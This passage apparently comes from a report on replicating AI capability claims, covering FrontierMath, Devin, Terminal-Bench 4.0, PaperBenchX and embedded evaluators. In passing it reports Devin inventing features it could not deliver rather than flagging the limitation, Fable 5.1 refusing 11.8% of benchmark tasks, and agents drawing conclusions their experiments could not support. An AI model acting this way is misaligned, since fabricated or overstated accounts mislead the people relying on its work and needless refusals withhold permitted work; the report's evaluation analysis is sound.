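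Results for the smaller model o3-mini suggest that set-up can account for a gap this large. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% OpenAI reported with a programming tool to the 11% Epoch AI got in its own scaffold. Epoch AI suggested that differences in the scaffold, computing power and set of problems might explain the gap, rather than a change in the model.

Epoch AI's result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's claim about an unreleased version using a great deal of computing power. But it refutes what many people took from the announcement, that the o3 they could soon use would solve a quarter of these problems under ordinary conditions. Epoch AI wasn't wholly independent, since OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it. That access would, if anything, have helped o3, so it can't explain Epoch AI's lower score.

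### A month with Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. One video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the real software faults in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems.

A team at the research company Answer.AI later spent a month giving Devin its own work. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), the team lists all 20 tasks:

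| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| modifying an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team's first task, moving data from the note-taking app Notion into a Google spreadsheet, worked well, and so did another early task, a program to track the positions of planets. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported two successes in two attempts. Later tasks that seemed similar failed, and the team found no pattern it could have used to predict which tasks would work.

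Some of the failures may be due to the tasks more than the agent. One of the inconclusive tasks asked for something the hosting service Railway didn't support, but Devin spent more than a day on it and made up features instead of pointing this out. Three failures involved nbdev, a programming tool the team relies on, which Devin could not work with. Leaving out those three and the inconclusive tasks raises the success rate only slightly, from 15% to 21% (3 of 14). The grading was informal, since the people who set each task also judged it, and they counted one piece of research as a success even though its code was partly wrong.

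Three successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%, which includes Cognition's 13.86%. Answer.AI's tasks were different from the benchmark's, so its result doesn't confirm the score, but it gives no reason to reject it either. The videos made Devin look far more capable than the score did. Anyone who read 13.86% as a rough guide to everyday work would have expected Devin to fail most of the time. The result applies to a 2024 product, and later versions may do much better.

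### Close agreement on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Outside tests sometimes come close to an earlier figure. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in software engineering and related work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* shows the benchmark's leaderboard, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the tasks twice in September, once with coding agents and once as part of a general index of model ability:

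| Model | Leaderboard | Artificial Analysis, coding agents | Artificial Analysis, general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% ± 2.8 | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% ± 3.8 | 37% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% ± 3.8 | – | 52% |

The first two columns for the two OpenAI models both come from runs in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The scores differ by 2.2 points for Astra and 0.3 for Sol, both within the leaderboard's margins for variation between runs. Readers can be fairly confident that Astra solves a little over half of these tasks.

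The comparison with Fable 5.1 varies more between the two sources. Astra and Fable are practically level on the leaderboard, but Astra leads by 7 points in the general index. The leaderboard ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, which may suit it better. A buyer could rely on Astra's score from either source, but one source is not enough to choose between the two models.

This agreement is closer to reproduction by a second team than to full replication, because both teams used the same 66 tasks. A grader that accepts faulty work will accept it in both teams' runs. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same tasks and updated graders. Two matching scores could not have shown that the graders needed updating. By late November, newer models had overtaken Astra's September score, led by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%.

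### What prevents replication

Outsiders often can't get the system that produced the original score. They couldn't buy the December version of o3, for example, and companies regularly withdraw old models. Even when a model is still available, its published score may include another model's work. In one benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.1 refused 11.8% of the tasks, and the system passed them to an older model, Opus 5, whose results count toward Fable 5.1's published score.

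Technical faults can look like failures of ability. In Epoch AI's test of Grok 4, eight of the 48 attempts ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally counted such attempts as wrong because it was short of time. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19% instead of 2%. That is very unlikely, since it solved only one of the other 40, but the published margin of 2 points doesn't account for the possibility.

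Many testers cannot afford to replicate results independently. A single evaluation on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard cost $3,300 for Astra and $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. A university group that tested several models over several runs on new tasks could easily exceed its yearly budget for such work.

Missing information is easier to fix, because developers could publish it. When Epoch AI discussed the gap between the o3-mini scores, it said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Epoch AI publishes its own prompt and code, and its logs for the public problems. But other groups can't repeat its main test, because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned.

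Terms of service can also discourage testers, particularly those who study misuse. A tester who checks whether an agent will help with a cyberattack may have to send requests that the company forbids, and could lose their account or face a legal claim.

### Protection, standards and access

One proposed remedy is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer commits not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. This would remove a risk for testers who already have access, but it wouldn't give them old versions, prompts or money.

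Standards for outside evaluators could cover payment and publication. Epoch AI's terms with xAI are a reasonable model, because Epoch AI disclosed the payment and kept the right to publish a bad result. METR's terms for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol were less satisfactory, because OpenAI could block publication.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company. They could test models before release and see prompts and logs that other testers can't. An evaluator with that access in December 2024 could have run the original o3 on fresh problems and determined how much of its score came from the model.

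Redactions in METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic kept readers from checking much of its reasoning, which shows a limit of inside access. Embedded evaluators who study a company's records also depend on what the company recorded. Embedded evaluation amounts to independent replication only if the evaluators can choose tasks, run the agents themselves and publish unfavourable results.

### Can agents do the replicating?

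If agents could replicate claims reliably, outside tests would need far less expert labour. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this ability. Agents were given 93 published papers from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, along with the scientific software each one needed. For each paper, the agent had to rebuild a key experiment and submit a program that ran it. Wu and colleagues then deleted the agent's results, ran the program from scratch without internet access, and graded only what it produced, so an agent couldn't pass by copying the published numbers into a report.

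Each task has a list of weighted criteria, with a median of 38 per task, and a full reproduction requires a score above 90%. If 38 criteria were weighted equally, an agent could miss at most three. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, fully reproducing 13 papers (13.98%) and scoring 59.08% on average. Fable 5.1 fully reproduced 12, so the ranking could easily change in a second run. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten systems achieved a full reproduction.

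Experts had first built a working version of every experiment, so impossible tasks don't explain these failures. The agents averaged about 62% on both building the model and running it, but 43% on the last stage, showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one photonics task, Astra earned full marks for running the model but 41.9% for validating the results. Similarly, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial completed the engineering but drew conclusions that their experiments couldn't support.

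The exact scores are open to some doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, graded the criteria that needed scientific judgement. Some tasks had time limits as short as four hours, and more time might have raised the scores.

Every paper in *PaperBenchX* has a result that experts could reproduce, but a replicator must also recognise claims that fail. Nguyen and colleagues tested agents on 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that people had already tried to replicate with new data. Twenty of those replications met the criteria for success and 19 did not, so an agent that always announced success would be right only 51% of the time. The agents designed and ran the analyses fairly well but had trouble finding new data, the step that distinguishes replication from reproduction. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so later agents may be better at searching for data.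 However, searching isn't enough for about half of the studies, because the human team had to run a new experiment.

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can replicate a claim about another agent. The results suggest that agents can already do much of the routine work, such as installing a harness and rerunning a benchmark, while people choose new tasks and interpret the findings. An agent's report that it has replicated a score also needs checking, ideally by rerunning the agent's code, as Wu and colleagues did.

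### When a replication fails

A developer can respond to a failed replication by arguing that the testers didn't elicit the agent's full capability. The o3-mini scores and the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that this objection is sometimes plausible.

A failed replication is weaker evidence against a claim if a competent tester would be likely to fail even when the claim is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and that a replication fails 95% of the time when the claim is false. If poor elicitation makes 40% of replications fail when the claim is true, a failure lowers her confidence to about 50%. If careful preparation cuts that rate to 10%, a failure lowers her confidence to about 20%.

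The most useful preparation for a replication is to reproduce a result that nobody disputes. Before Epoch AI tested the model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company's servers, it checked on public benchmarks that the model performed as well there as on DeepSeek's own. This ruled out one explanation for a low score. When those servers then produced many errors, Epoch AI retried a random sample of 100 problems until every attempt finished. This gave a larger margin of error but avoided counting server errors as wrong answers.

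A fair replicator should make the usual checks of the grader and the logs, ask the developer for its recommended settings, and allow a comparable budget. Letting the developer review the results before publication, without the power to veto them, can expose mistakes. If the developer identifies a specific fault, the replicator should correct it and rerun the test.

A replicator can't be expected to copy a set-up that the developer keeps secret. If an agent fails under the best public settings, the developer's engineers may still get better results in private. But the failure is good evidence against a claim about what customers can achieve, because they have to use the same public settings.
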